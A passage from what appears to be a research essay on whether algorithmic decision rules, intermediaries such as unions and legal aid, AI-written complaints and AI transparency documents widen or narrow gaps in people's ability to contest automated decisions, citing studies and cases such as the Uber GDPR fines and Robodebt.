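If the lender was using a cutoff of 65, however, the subsidy gives it a reason to raise the cutoff to 70, and then nobody in group B gains. An applicant with an honest score of 62 used to pay 0.6 to reach 65 and now pays 0.8 to reach 70. Group A loses too, because people starting at 55 to 59 no longer get loans and those at 60 to 69 pay more. Only the lender is better off, provided the subsidy costs it less than the mistakes did.

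Hu and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when the lender has to weigh the cost of the subsidy against its mistakes. In one of their examples, where scores run from 0 to 1, the lender chooses to pay 44% of group B's costs and raises its threshold from 0.398 to 0.546. It approved every qualified person in group B before the subsidy but refuses some afterwards. Their cost formula implies that someone in group B with an honest score of 0.36 pays 0.93 to pass instead of 0.37. A lender can avoid this by keeping its old threshold, but it would then give up much of the accuracy that made the subsidy attractive.

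### Who learns a hidden rule?

If gaming causes the problem, hiding the rule seems to solve it. If the rule were completely hidden, the lender in the example could use a threshold of 60. Nobody would know how to game it, so the lender would approve exactly the right people in both groups without burdening them. Everybody would be at least as well off as under an announced threshold of 70.

Complete secrecy is hard to maintain, though. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that a quick Google search suggested over 50,000 websites contained the phrase "hack your credit score". In Germany, the OpenSCHUFA project collected data from volunteers to try to reverse-engineer SCHUFA's secret score.

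When people know a hidden rule only roughly, the results can be worse than if the rule were disclosed. Suppose the lender keeps a threshold of 70 secret and everyone in group A believes it is 67. People starting at 60 to 66 raise their scores to 67, and the lender refuses them. Those at 67 to 69 think they are safe and do nothing, so the lender refuses them too. Because of a 3-point error, everyone from 60 to 69 misses out on a loan they could have gotten had they known the threshold.

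Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study this effect. They define the price of opacity as the lender's error rate when it hides its rule minus its error rate when it publishes the same rule. Let E be the share of people who would pass under disclosure but fail under secrecy, and e the error rate under disclosure. At most e of these people can be ones the lender was wrong to approve, so secrecy corrects at most e mistakes and creates at least E − e new ones. Therefore

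price of opacity ≥ E − 2e,

and secrecy makes the lender less accurate whenever E is more than twice e. The price can also be negative, because misinformed applicants sometimes fail to game a rule they would otherwise have beaten.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated how applicants would respond, using 20,222 loan requests from the peer-to-peer lending site Prosper, to estimate how many errors hiding the rule might add. Hiding it added about 9 percentage points to the error rate when applicants could learn from only a few earlier decisions, and still added about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. With few examples, roughly half of the creditworthy applicants who would have passed under disclosure failed.

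Prosper also had a social network, so the researchers could examine what users would have learned from their contacts and their contacts' contacts. One woman would have got her loan without changing her data, but nearly all her contacts had been refused, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her data and was refused. For another, the changes needed to get a loan would have been worthwhile, but she had few contacts to learn from and wrongly concluded that they were not worth making. Secrecy thus favours people who know many successful applicants.

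*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models the same process for groups and treats all changes as real improvement. Its model lets us compare unequal information with unequal costs. Suppose a lender gives three features weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are also the right weights for predicting repayment. People improve each feature whose weight they know in proportion to that weight, and their true quality rises by the sum of the squares of those weights. Group A has worked out the first and third weights from its contacts, and group B has worked out only the third.

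| Situation | Improvement in A | Improvement in B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule, equal costs | 5/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 5 |
| Disclosed rule, equal costs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden rule, B's costs doubled | 5/9 | 1/18 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Disclosed rule, B's costs doubled | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

When costs are equal, disclosure removes the gap. When group B's costs are twice as high, disclosure makes its improvement nine times as large and cuts the ratio between the groups' improvements from 10 to 2, but the absolute difference stays at one half. Whether disclosure reduces inequality in the second case therefore depends on whether inequality is measured by the ratio or the difference. Disclosure is clearly better for group B in both cases.

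Bechavod and colleagues prove that a lack of information alone doesn't make a group worse than it started if one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's. When costs differ in more complicated ways, a group can get worse even if the decision-maker is trying to maximise total improvement. If everybody knows the rule and the decision-maker uses the most accurate one, no group gets worse.

They also ran the model on two real datasets with equal costs. The gap in improvement between more and less educated people was 0.05 in Taiwanese credit data and 0.20 in the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records. These figures are weak evidence about real information gaps, because the researchers assumed that people learn from others with similar schooling.

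### Would partial disclosure be fairer?

A lender could also disclose its rule vaguely. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) models this as a noisy signal of the rule's true weights. If people take the signal at face value, more noise narrows the gap in net benefit (the gain in score minus the burden of achieving it) between people who can change more easily and people who find it harder. Those who can change more easily change more, so they also waste more effort on changes that don't help. With enough noise, they end up worse off than the other group.

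This kind of equality can leave both groups much worse off. With the costs and weights that Avasarala and colleagues use in an illustration, their formulas give an average net benefit under full disclosure of 0.375 for the advantaged group, which has low costs, and 0.167 for the disadvantaged group. At the noise level that makes the groups equal, both get 0.034. The disadvantaged group loses about 80% of its benefit and the advantaged group about 91%.

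People who weigh the signal against what they already believed waste less effort. The gap between the groups then stays within limits, and is often smallest at an intermediate level of disclosure. But as long as the rule stays the same, each group does best when it knows the rule exactly, because it can then choose the changes worth making.

The arguments for and against disclosure therefore conflict less than they seem to. If the rule stays fixed, disclosure helps both people who can easily change what the rule measures and people who find it harder, though it usually helps the second group less. That second group can lose if the lender tightens its rule in response, or if loans or places are limited, because the extra people who qualify from group A then displace some from group B. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Milli and colleagues compare a disclosed rule with a partly known one. Their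 results are a reason to watch what lenders do after disclosure, but only a weak argument for secrecy.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested how people respond to a real rule. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as Kenyan lending apps do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from offering loans, so in some weeks they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings in cash if the app classified them as high earners. Some participants saw only this goal, while others also saw the app's formula and could calculate how much each change in their phone use would pay.

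The formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and penalised outgoing texts. Compared with weeks without a reward, participants who didn't see the formula made about 7 fewer calls and sent about 14 more texts, both changes in the wrong direction. Those who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts. These estimates are very noisy, and none of the four changes is statistically distinguishable from zero, but they fit the idea that people guess badly when the rule is hidden.

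In other weeks, the researchers paid people to change one behaviour at a time, which let them estimate how easily each person could do so. People who said they had good technical skills found it about 10% easier, a far smaller gap than the twofold difference in the worked example. If change were only 10% harder for group B than for group A, people in group B could gain 9 points, and a threshold of 70 would wrongly refuse only those starting at 60.

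Individuals differed much more. Someone at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy to game the rule as someone at the 10th. This figure is less certain, because the researchers had to shrink noisy individual estimates heavily to get a usable distribution. Differences in the wider population could easily be larger, because the researchers coached all participants on how to change their behaviour, and everyone in the study owned a smartphone and could travel to the research centre.

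Disclosure made predictions worse, as lenders fear. It raised the typical error of a standard formula across three targets (income, intelligence and phone activity) from $4.00 to $4.93, or 23%. But Björkegren and colleagues also designed a formula that gave less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake, such as sending texts. When disclosed, this formula had an error of $4.31, only 8% more than the standard formula had when hidden. A lender can therefore protect itself by changing which behaviour its formula relies on, instead of raising its threshold.

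This defence can also hurt applicants, because features that are hard to fake are often hard to improve. A rule based entirely on facts nobody can change would be safe from gaming but would give applicants no recourse.

### What is known about real applicants

People respond to rules when benefits depend on them. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who could join social programmes. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16% in a later survey. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, one of the five most common reasons for saving in a digital account was to qualify for a bigger loan.

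The Colombian and Indonesian cases mostly concern gaming, but a loan applicant who saves more could be making a real improvement. The difference matters because the theorems that predict harm to group B assume gaming. None of these studies measured how much of what real loan applicants do is improvement.

The assumption that people respond perfectly looks wrong even in the Kenyan experiment, where participants had the formula and a calculator. The same experiment gives some support for the assumption of unequal costs, but only for cash rewards and only by technical skill, with no estimate by income or education. People may plausibly learn hidden rules from their contacts, but the studies of Prosper and the two datasets simulated that learning.

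The lender's response is the least tested step. None of these studies observed a real lender disclose its rule, see applicants adapt and then raise its threshold, although most of the predicted harm to people who find it hard to adapt depends on lenders doing this.

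## Does help from unions, lawyers or AI assistants narrow the gap?

People who can't contest a decision alone can sometimes have an intermediary do it for them. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 after a human rights group complained on behalf of 171 French drivers. According to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software suspended drivers when it flagged possible fraud or their ratings fell too low, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The AP found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

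Several intermediaries worked on the case. Brahim Ben Ali gathered the complainants. He is a driver who told an inquiry of the French Assemblée nationale that he had helped found a local drivers' group in 2018. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO helped the complainants get their data out of Uber, according to its *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026). The Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, then filed a collective complaint with the French regulator, the CNIL. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) dates the complaint to 2020, with additions in 2021. The file went to the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the AP opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The decision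 came about six years after the complaint.

The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for poor information, and €290 million in 2024, for sending drivers' data to the United States. The three fines total about €1.12 billion, or €6.6 million for each driver who complained, but the money goes to the Dutch state. Drivers who want compensation need a separate lawsuit. PersonalData.IO was still preparing one in August 2026, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

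The drivers had also wanted their data so they could prove in French employment tribunals that they were really employees. In *Uber condamné à une amende de 10 millions d'euros* (2024), LDH expected the first fine to get them access, but only once Uber's appeal against it was over.

Uber has appealed against the latest fine too, and no court has issued a final ruling. The company told Sterling that suspensions were usually brief, that software never made the decision to remove anyone permanently, and that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes temporary suspensions, which also cost drivers income. The size of the fine doesn't depend directly on how many drivers lost work. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's turnover, compared with a legal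 maximum of 4%.

The EDPB reports that Uber has stopped the violations. If the complaint contributed to that, it helped every Uber driver in Europe, including those who had never heard of the GDPR. But the last incidents date from 2022, four years before the fine, so Uber may have changed its system because of the investigation or other lawsuits, or for its own reasons.

### Thirteen drivers in Amsterdam

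Other drivers went to court instead of to a regulator. The App Drivers & Couriers Union in Britain and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that collects data about platforms on workers' behalf, backed cases in Amsterdam against Uber and its competitor Ola. The drivers partly lost the first round in March 2021, when the district court held that Uber's deactivations were not solely automated but that Ola's automatic penalties fell under Article 22 (Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*).

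The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the finding on Uber in April 2023. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* describes three linked cases involving four drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud, and six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers who wanted their data. Uber said that staff in Krakow had reviewed the fraud cases. The court found that this review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not shown the reviewers' qualifications. It also rejected the argument that explanations would reveal trade secrets, and ordered the companies to explain how they used drivers' profiles to set pay and hand out work.

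Uber still didn't explain the dismissals properly. In October 2023 the district court found that it had given two of the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, and nothing useful about the software. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the court put the penalties due to the two drivers at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports that a third driver had received a sufficient explanation. The penalties were for Uber's delay in explaining the dismissals, and the two drivers would still have to show that the fraud allegations were false.

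Without the union, these drivers would probably have stopped at the first defeat. Most people who lose in court to a multinational can't pay for an appeal. The drivers won theirs on the question of what employees in another country did when they looked at a case, which an individual would find hard to prove.

### Who may complain for somebody else

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise an organisation to complain or sue on their behalf. The organisation must be non-profit, have aims in the public interest and be active in data protection, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 80 GDPR*. LDH could easily meet these conditions. An ordinary trade union might have to argue that it qualifies, which is one reason to work with a specialist such as Worker Info Exchange.

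The organisation can claim compensation for people only where national law allows it. Member states may also let organisations act without a mandate from the people affected, but not to claim compensation. In many countries, somebody has to find these people and get their signatures first. Those who never noticed the decision benefit only if the case leads to a ban or a change to the system.

Dutch law goes further with an opt-out system, in which a collective claim covers everybody in the affected group who doesn't withdraw. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that claimants can set up an organisation for a single case and run little risk of paying the other side's costs, and that law firms and commercial funders have become very active as a result. These features help a driver with no money or legal knowledge, though ECIPE presents them as a warning about excessive litigation.

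However, litigation funders choose cases they expect to be profitable. Suppose a case costs €3 million, has an even chance of success, and earns the funder a quarter of any compensation. The funder breaks even only if the total compensation is at least €24 million (0.5 × 0.25 × 24 = 3). That requires average losses of €480 per person if 50,000 people are affected, but €48,000 if only 500 are. A commercial funder would therefore be more interested in a system that slightly underpays every driver than in one that wrongly dismisses a few hundred. In September 2026, drivers started a Europe-wide collective action against Uber over its dynamic pay system, according to Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026).

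A union can have reasons to act other than winning damages. In the Amsterdam cases, the companies objected that drivers were abusing their data rights to gain bargaining power. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the district court disagreed. The EU negotiators' draft on abusive access requests could reopen the question for unions that want data for a lawsuit.

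### Benefit agencies: how the systems were stopped

Australia's Robodebt scheme accused people of having been overpaid benefits after its software spread their yearly income evenly over fortnights. Some objected and won. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard such appeals, ruled in March 2017 that averaged income didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the system. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so the next person had to make the same argument from scratch.

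Victoria Legal Aid, which is publicly funded, then took test cases to the Federal Court. After it sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with little to decide. The organisation found another client, Deanna Amato, and in November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averages alone that month, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling.

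The law firm Gordon Legal ran a class action on a no-win, no-fee basis. The judge who approved the settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Besides refunds, the group received A$112 million before legal costs were deducted, equivalent to about A$290 for each person who had paid. In September 2025, after a royal commission had uncovered more evidence, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

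People who objected individually had less success in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority used a risk model that included nationality as a factor to choose which claims officials should check. It then demanded that parents repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes, such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. Parents who appealed usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

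Eva González Pérez, a lawyer with a small practice, noticed that many parents who used her husband's childcare agency had lost their benefits at the same time. She fought their cases for years. The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking for documents. The state paid for lawyers to help affected parents with their compensation claims only after the government resigned in January 2021.

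The Dutch case is weaker evidence about automated decisions than Robodebt is, because officials demanded the repayments and a court upheld the rule behind them. A better explanation of the risk model would not have changed what the parents owed under that rule.

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to set how many hours of home care disabled people received. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Nurses could not explain the result or change it. Legal Aid of Arkansas argued that clients had no real way to challenge a cut that nobody could explain, and its lawsuit revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In 2018, a state judge struck down the rule adopting the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice. The judge didn't have to decide whether the algorithm was any good, and the state could introduce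 a different assessment system.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had more success on the substance in Idaho, where a formula cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the ACLU sued in 2012, obtained it through the court, and learned that its developers had discarded about two-thirds of their data because of errors and gaps. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional, and the state settled the following year. About 4,000 people benefited, and a preliminary order had protected their budgets during the case.

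Ordinary objections did not stop the system in any of these four cases. A successful objection usually changed only one person's result, and an organization that expects few objections can concede each one and keep using the system. The intermediaries helped by comparing cases. A missing signature makes one parent look careless, but hundreds of similar cases from the same agency suggest that something is wrong with the agency's accusers.

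### How much difference does a representative make?

An intermediary can leave a person with fewer steps to complete to get a remedy. In the earlier five-step example, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.8 at each step, the first group was 1.8 times as likely to finish. Suppose people only have to notice the problem and contact a union, which does the rest. If the union never fails, 81% of the first group and 64% of the second get a remedy, and the ratio falls to 1.27. If the union can take only one case in ten, chosen at random, those figures fall to 8.1% and 6.4%, so the ratio stays at 1.27 but most people in both groups get no help.

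Legal help is scarce in the United States. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid with federal money, estimated in 2022 that people on low incomes got too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Organisations that take its money also cannot bring class actions, so Legal Aid of Arkansas could sue only for a handful of named clients. The ACLU, which doesn't take the money, could represent everyone affected in Idaho.

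The cases that intermediaries accept are not typical of the rest. Legal aid offices and campaign groups tend to look for a fault that affects thousands of people in the same way. They are less likely to take on an applicant whose credit file lists somebody else's loan, because her case, though good, would be of little use as a precedent.

Randomised trials avoid this selection, and their results are mixed. James Greiner and Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak (2012) randomly offered legal help to some of the people who had asked a student-run Harvard clinic to assist with unemployment benefit appeals. About three-quarters of claimants won whether or not they got the offer, and the offer delayed cases by roughly two weeks. Some claimants who weren't offered help found a lawyer elsewhere. People who call a legal aid clinic are also probably more determined than most, so the trial can't show how much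 a lawyer would help someone who otherwise wouldn't appeal.

In two later trials, Greiner, Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy offered tenants facing eviction in Massachusetts either full representation or only coaching and help with forms. In one court, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with one-third of those offered the lighter help. In the other court there was no clear difference. How the judges worked may explain part of the contrast between the courts, since a judge who asks the right questions does some of a lawyer's job. Coaching and help with forms is also the closest human equivalent to what most people now get from an AI assistant.

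The EU is trying to make some of this help less dependent on charity. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for a Platform Work Directive would have let workers' representatives consult an expert on algorithmic management, at the platform's expense if it had more than 500 workers in the country, according to Clifford and colleagues. The directive adopted in 2024 includes a version of that rule, and member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, so drivers need a representative less often.

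### Complaints written with AI

An AI assistant costs little or nothing, answers at once and can be used even for small cases. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of the text in complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) was written with the help of a language model. Across 687,241 complaints submitted between January 2022 and August 2024, the share rose from almost none before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to about 18% by 2024.

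The method doesn't label individual complaints, which detectors often get wrong. It compares how often words occur in text by people and in text by language models, and then finds the mixture that best fits the complaints as a whole:

frequency in complaints = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

If a word occurs in 1% of human sentences, 6% of AI sentences and 2% of the sentences in the complaints, then α is (2 − 1)/(6 − 1), or 20%. The real calculation does this for many words at once.

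Use was slightly higher in areas with less education (19.9%) than in areas with more (17.4%). This is unusual for a new technology, and it is the best evidence that AI assistants reach people whom data rights mostly have not. But use was much higher in cities than in rural areas (18.2% compared with 10.9%). The figures also describe areas rather than individuals, so the people using AI in a less educated area could be its graduates. And some of the text may come from credit repair firms, which may well have more customers in such areas.

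Even if the figures are right, a difference of 2.5 points in use can't close much of the gap by itself. If AI help raised every user's chance of relief by 10 percentage points, the average chance would rise by 1.99 points in less educated areas and 1.74 in more educated ones, narrowing the gap by 0.25 points. The gap in payments between the richest and poorest areas was about two points in Haendler and Heimer's earlier data. AI would have to help people with weak complaints much more than people with good ones to narrow that gap substantially. If it added 10 points for the first group and 5 for the second, the gap would narrow by 1.1 points.

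Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim ran an AI detector over more than 820,000 complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and found that those probably written with a language model were more likely to bring relief from the company. This may be partly because people who use AI are younger, more persistent or better prepared, so Shin and Kim also ran preregistered experiments in which participants judged complaints with and without a language model's edits. Participants found the edited complaints more persuasive. Shin and Kim suggest that the model improves several qualities at once, such as clarity and politeness, so the edited complaints appeal to readers with different tastes.

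These experiments are good evidence that editing makes a complaint more convincing to a human reader. They are weaker evidence that it changes how companies respond, since companies often answer by template, or that it gets people more money. Haendler and Heimer's newer results suggest that explicitly requesting a refund and attaching documents help. A chatbot can tell someone to ask for a specific sum and attach a bank statement, but the person still has to find the statement.

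The weakest writers may gain the most from AI help. When Jonathan Choi, Amy Monahan and Daniel Schwarcz gave law students GPT-4 for tasks that included drafting a complaint, the students worked much faster, and the lowest-performing ones improved the most. But everyone in that study was training to be a lawyer, and nobody has shown the same effect among people who struggle to read the refusal.

### Appeals, and advice that loses them

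Several services now write health insurance appeals from a denial letter and a few answers about the patient. Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health do this for free, and Claimable charges about $40. Claimable reported in 2025 that more than 80% of its appeals succeeded. That is far above the 34% success rate for marketplace claims but no better than the rate for Medicare Advantage, where nearly all appellants do not use Claimable. Claimable also focuses on particular treatments, so it can gather the relevant studies in advance and avoid hopeless cases.

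AI tools that draft appeal letters probably affect how many people appeal more than how good their letters are. Patients formally appeal about 0.3% of denied marketplace insurance claims, so a tool that led them to appeal one more in every hundred denials would more than quadruple the number of appeals, even if its letters were no better than the patients' own.

The same thing worries tribunals. The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears claims about dismissal, has named AI tools as one cause of a steep rise in its caseload. One worker used ChatGPT to prepare a claim that he filed about two and a half years after losing his job, although the time limit was 21 days. The commission dismissed the claim as hopeless and criticised his reliance on the chatbot. He lost little except time, but his former employer had to respond, and the commission had to deal with the claim while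 better ones waited.

Wrong advice can also hurt people with an arguable case. In 2023 a British taxpayer, Felicity Harber, appealed against a penalty and cited nine tribunal decisions. ChatGPT or a similar tool had invented all nine. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known this, but she lost. Lawyers have databases for checking citations and a professional duty to check them, while people with no other help may turn to a chatbot because they can't check the law themselves.

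Today's models invent far fewer court cases than those of 2023, but even a better model depends on what the user tells it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this in medicine with 1,298 members of the British public. Given a full description of a patient, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who described the same patient to the models in their own words named one less than 35% of the time, no better than people without a chatbot. They left out details or missed the right answer among several suggestions.

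The models in that experiment are old, and a newer one might ask more questions. But the applicant with someone else's loan in her file would run into the same difficulty. If she asks a chatbot how to get approved with an income of 30, she gets advice about earning more. The chatbot can suggest that the lender's figure is wrong only after she mentions that she owes 4 or it asks about her debts.

AI can also help legal aid workers. Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim (2024) gave about 200 of them in the United States access to AI tools, and about 90% said they worked more productively. If their productivity did rise as they reported, a legal aid office could take more clients and still have a lawyer check each letter, which would reduce the two main risks for people who use a chatbot alone.

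### When both sides have assistants

In *Agentic Inequality* (2025), Matthew Sharp, Omer Bilgin, Iason Gabriel and Lewis Hammond consider AI agents that act for people instead of only advising them. They distinguish between inequality in access to agents, in their quality, and in how many each person can run. They argue that agents differ from earlier tools because they compete directly with one another. In their view, wide access to good agents would give ordinary people something like the staff that rich people already have, but agents could add to existing advantages if the best ones stay expensive.

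The availability of help with appeals has improved faster than its quality, since free chatbots can write a decent letter. Quality could become more important as insurers and lenders use their own models to respond. In simulated price negotiations, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on stronger models got better deals against agents built on weaker ones. Proving a fact differs from bargaining over a price, and a bank statement showing the correct debt should be enough to win regardless of who has the better model. A better model could bring a bigger advantage in disputes about medical necessity or fairness, which leave more room for argument.

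More appeals also mean less time for each. A reviewer who works 40 hours a week has 24 minutes per appeal if 100 arrive each week, and six minutes if 400 do. Fluent writing also stops being a sign of a serious case when every letter is fluent. If reviewers rely on the evidence instead, people with good documents benefit, whatever their schooling. If reviewers let software sort the appeals, someone who appealed against an automated decision may get another automated decision.

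Agencies may also make filing harder, as the CFPB did in June 2026 when it added steps to its complaint form. The consequences depend on the kind of barrier. Consider again the two homeowners with a 60% chance of a tax reduction, worth $120 on average to the one with the $200,000 home and $600 to the one with the $1 million home. Add a second owner of a $1 million home whose case is weak, with a 10% chance of success, so that an appeal is worth $100 on average. Suppose filing costs $150 in time and trouble by hand and $30 with AI:

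| How people file | Cost if the case is strong | Cost if the case is weak | Strong case, $200,000 home | Strong case, $1 million home | Weak case, $1 million home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $150 | $150 | Doesn't file | Files | Doesn't file |
| With AI | $30 | $30 | Files | Files | Files |
| With AI, plus a $100 fee | $130 | $130 | Doesn't file | Files | Doesn't file |
| With AI, plus a $100 fee refunded to winners | $70 | $120 | Files | Files | Doesn't file |

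AI assistants help poorer owners contest decisions, but they also bring in more weak cases. A flat fee would keep out both and restore the original gap. A $100 fee refunded to owners who win would keep out only the weak cases, because an owner with a 60% chance of winning expects to lose $40, while one with a 10% chance expects to lose $90. This assumes that owners can judge their chances and that poorer owners can spare $100 until the decision. An agency could address the second problem by waiving the fee for people on low incomes.

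Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. Since April 2025 it has charged law firms and claims companies up to £250 for each case they bring beyond a small free allowance, and much less if the complaint succeeds. Consumers who complain themselves and charities that help consumers for free pay nothing. The charge gives commercial representatives a reason to check a case before sending it, though cautious representatives may also drop clients whose cases are good but hard to prove.

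AI assistants have probably narrowed the gap in who manages to file a coherent complaint. The evidence that they narrow the gap in who gets a remedy is much weaker, since neither Liang and colleagues nor Shin and Kim compared outcomes by education. A blocked driver who uses a chatbot to write to Uber also doesn't learn from it that 170 others have written about the same thing. The companies that run these assistants could find such patterns, if users agreed to share their cases, and pass them to a regulator or a legal aid office that could challenge the system itself.

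## Does governing AI through transparency favour sophisticated principals?

A chatbot that helps someone write an appeal works under other people's instructions as well as hers. The company that trained it decided how it should generally behave, and the business that put it on a website may have added its own rules. An AI system's principals are the people and organisations it is supposed to act for. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, names three kinds: Anthropic, the "operators" that build products on Claude, and the users who talk to it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar chain of command, from OpenAI through developers to users.

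If an employer uses a language model to sift CVs, the employer is the operator and probably the user too. A rejected applicant is usually a third party rather than a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to consider third parties' interests, but Claude need not follow their instructions. A law that gave every principal full information about the model could therefore still leave the applicant without any information.

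### What developers disclose, and to whom

Behaviour specifications, like the two above, describe how a company wants its models to act. System cards report how the company tested a particular model and the results. Safety frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities the company watches for and what it will do if a model has them.

Transparency-based governance makes some of this disclosure compulsory and relies on others to act on it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and a report before they release a new model, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and, every three months, send it their assessments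 of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, as the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains. The public gets only an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents, starting in 2027. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires a behaviour specification.

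Operators know more about a deployment than users do because they write part of its instructions. Under Anthropic's rules, an operator can change Claude's defaults, limit it to certain subjects and stop users from altering its behaviour, usually without giving a reason. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't take its remarks as advice about delays. A customer who asks will learn that Claude can't discuss the subject, but perhaps not why. Users often can't see the operator's instructions, so even those who have read Claude's whole constitution don't know which rules apply in their chat.

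Large customers can also run tests. Suppose a shopping assistant should recommend two equally good products equally often, but recommends one of them 55% of the time. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs about 780 answers. A business can automate that in an afternoon for very little money. A shopper who asks once cannot detect the bias, and the low price helps her only if she knows how to design such a test.

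A sophisticated principal is an organisation with the knowledge, money or staff to read, test and act on what developers disclose, and being large isn't enough to make an organisation one. The University of California, San Francisco, has collected OpenAI's usage policies, behaviour specification and security documents on one page, *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*. But according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), institutions such as hospitals, schools and public agencies lack information about a model's risks, how its developer tested it and what changed between versions. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues that businesses that build a model into a larger product need more than a description of the model, because many risks depend on how the product's parts work together.

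### Who knows about the documents?

Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build models or products with it, and 56 who work on AI policy. They asked about system cards and about model cards, the shorter documents that describe a single model. They also asked which of 13 transparency features, such as source citations and independent audits, were available in a tool the respondent used:

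| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |
| Know of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Features reported as available, on average | 47% | 65% | 60% |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |

All three groups rated the features about equally important, at 82 to 84 out of 100, so lower interest doesn't seem to be why users miss out. Users who knew of system cards found them less useful than builders did (69 compared with 80 out of 100).

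The survey compares occupations, so it can't show that richer or better-educated users benefit more. Builders may also use professional tools that display more information. The availability figures exclude everyone who answered "I don't know", and 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether independent audits were available. People who know of a system card haven't necessarily read it. The 29% is probably too high for the general public, since most of the users came from Prolific and people tend to overclaim this kind of knowledge, as they did in the Dutch survey.

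Many of the documents suit builders better than anyone else. Almost all the model cards that *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) analysed state the model's intended uses, and many include code examples, but fewer discuss its limitations. Claude's constitution is in ordinary prose, but *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts its length at more than 35,000 tokens. That is roughly 26,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading.

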